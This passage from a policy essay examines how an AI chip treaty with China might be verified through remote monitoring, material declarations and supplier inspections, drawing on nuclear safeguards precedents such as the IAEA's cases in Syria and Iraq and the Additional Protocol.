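How much localization matters depends on what China agrees to. Under the least demanding arrangement, foreign governments would monitor Chinese plants only from outside. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites the SALT I agreements of 1972 as a precedent. Their only formal means of verification were satellites and other remote technology, because the Soviet Union rejected inspections for fear of espionage.

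Missile silos were suited to satellite monitoring because they were large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A satellite might also spot a new fab under construction, but a government could fit a small one into an existing factory or next to a declared fab, where trucks full of chemicals would look normal.

Localization does the most damage here because outsiders would lose supplier and customs records and get nothing in return. They would still have ASML's list, data on electricity use, spies, intercepted messages and, for some years, sales records for immersion resist.

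### Declarations without inspectors

China might instead report its fabs' wafer starts and its suppliers' deliveries but refuse to let anyone check them on site. Baker argues that even false reports help, because detailed false claims are easier to disprove than vague ones.

In one of his examples, Syria bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral with ordinary industrial uses. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the barite was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The agency concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor.

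Chip materials allow a similar check because a fab uses them in fairly steady proportions. To hide the example fab, China would have to leave 20,000 blank wafers, 1,400 litres of immersion resist and 120,000 litres of slurry out of every month's reports. If it left out the wafers but not the slurry, the declared fabs would appear to be using too much slurry for the number of wafers they reported. The false figures would also have to match the suppliers' published accounts, their imports of ingredients and the power use of their plants.

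A competent government could hide the missing materials. It controls every Chinese source of data, and it could spread the missing amounts over several suppliers and call them waste. At 2,000 wafers a month, these amounts would be within normal variation, so the government wouldn't need to falsify much. The Syrian lie also failed because of shipping documents, but a material made and used inside China may never have any that foreigners can see.

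### Inspectors at Chinese suppliers

If inspectors could work inside China, the first argument would lose most of its force. They would not have to guess the domestic share, because they could measure domestic deliveries, D, and use

W = (M + D) / u

With 90% of the resist made in China, a 5% error in D would change the estimate by only 4.5%, compared with the fourfold range in the earlier table. Localization might simplify verification, since one government could order all the suppliers to cooperate.

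Inspectors at a resist plant could compare the resin that arrives with the resist that leaves, allowing for stock and waste, without needing the recipe. They could also seal the bottles and check the seals at the fab. Because KrF resin absorbs so much 193 nm light, a simple optical test should reveal whether a bottle labelled KrF contains ArF resist, though probably not whether the ArF resist is the immersion type. At the fab, Scher and Thiergart propose inventory audits, cameras and staff interviews, and consider such inspections highly feasible in less than a year. An audit could also catch a fab that falsely reported 2.4 ml per coat, because inspectors could read the setting on the machine.

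The history of nuclear safeguards is a warning against relying on this alone. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons had to declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors checked the accounts at the declared sites. As far as Baker can find, no state has tried to divert enough material for a weapon from a site under these safeguards. But the system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, and in the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq had used secret sites to come close to making nuclear weapons.

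Input-based verification has the same weakness for chips. Inspectors could account for every bottle of resist at Dinglong's plant and learn nothing about a second plant that supplied only the hidden fab. To supply the small fab, that plant would have to make about five litres of immersion resist a day, which is laboratory scale. Hiding a wafer plant would be harder, but the fab could use old wafers or ones that a supplier had recorded as rejects.

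Chip production is in some ways harder to verify than nuclear weapons production. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and inspectors can find stray particles by wiping a cloth over a surface. Getting enough of either is also the hardest step in making a bomb, so it makes sense for inspectors to focus on the material. Resist, slurry and acid leave no comparable trace outside the plant, and the hardest part of making a 7 nm chip is running the process. Inspectors would easily recognise a fab once they were inside, but they would first need to know which building to enter.

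After Iraq, governments created the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which states report more of their nuclear industry, including mines and centrifuge manufacturing, and inspectors can visit almost any location. Baker knows of no major failure where this stronger system applies, though there have been few serious attempts to beat it. The agency still depends on outside help. It has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of them mainly from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers after the Gulf War.

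The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran extended monitoring furthest up the supply chain, covering uranium mines and mills and the production of centrifuges. It also required Iran to get approval for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. A chip treaty could do both by sending inspectors to the plants that make resin and monomers, and by requiring approval for imports of immersion resist while China still needs them. Import approval would be worth agreeing on early, because it would give the verifier several years of records showing how much resist each declared fab normally uses.

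Inspectors would also need the right to inspect a site that China had not declared if they received a tip about it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for such challenge inspections, but the Executive Council must approve them, and its members must agree on any action it initiates. The first two members would be the United States and China, so as Article III is worded, China could veto an inspection of its own suspected fab.
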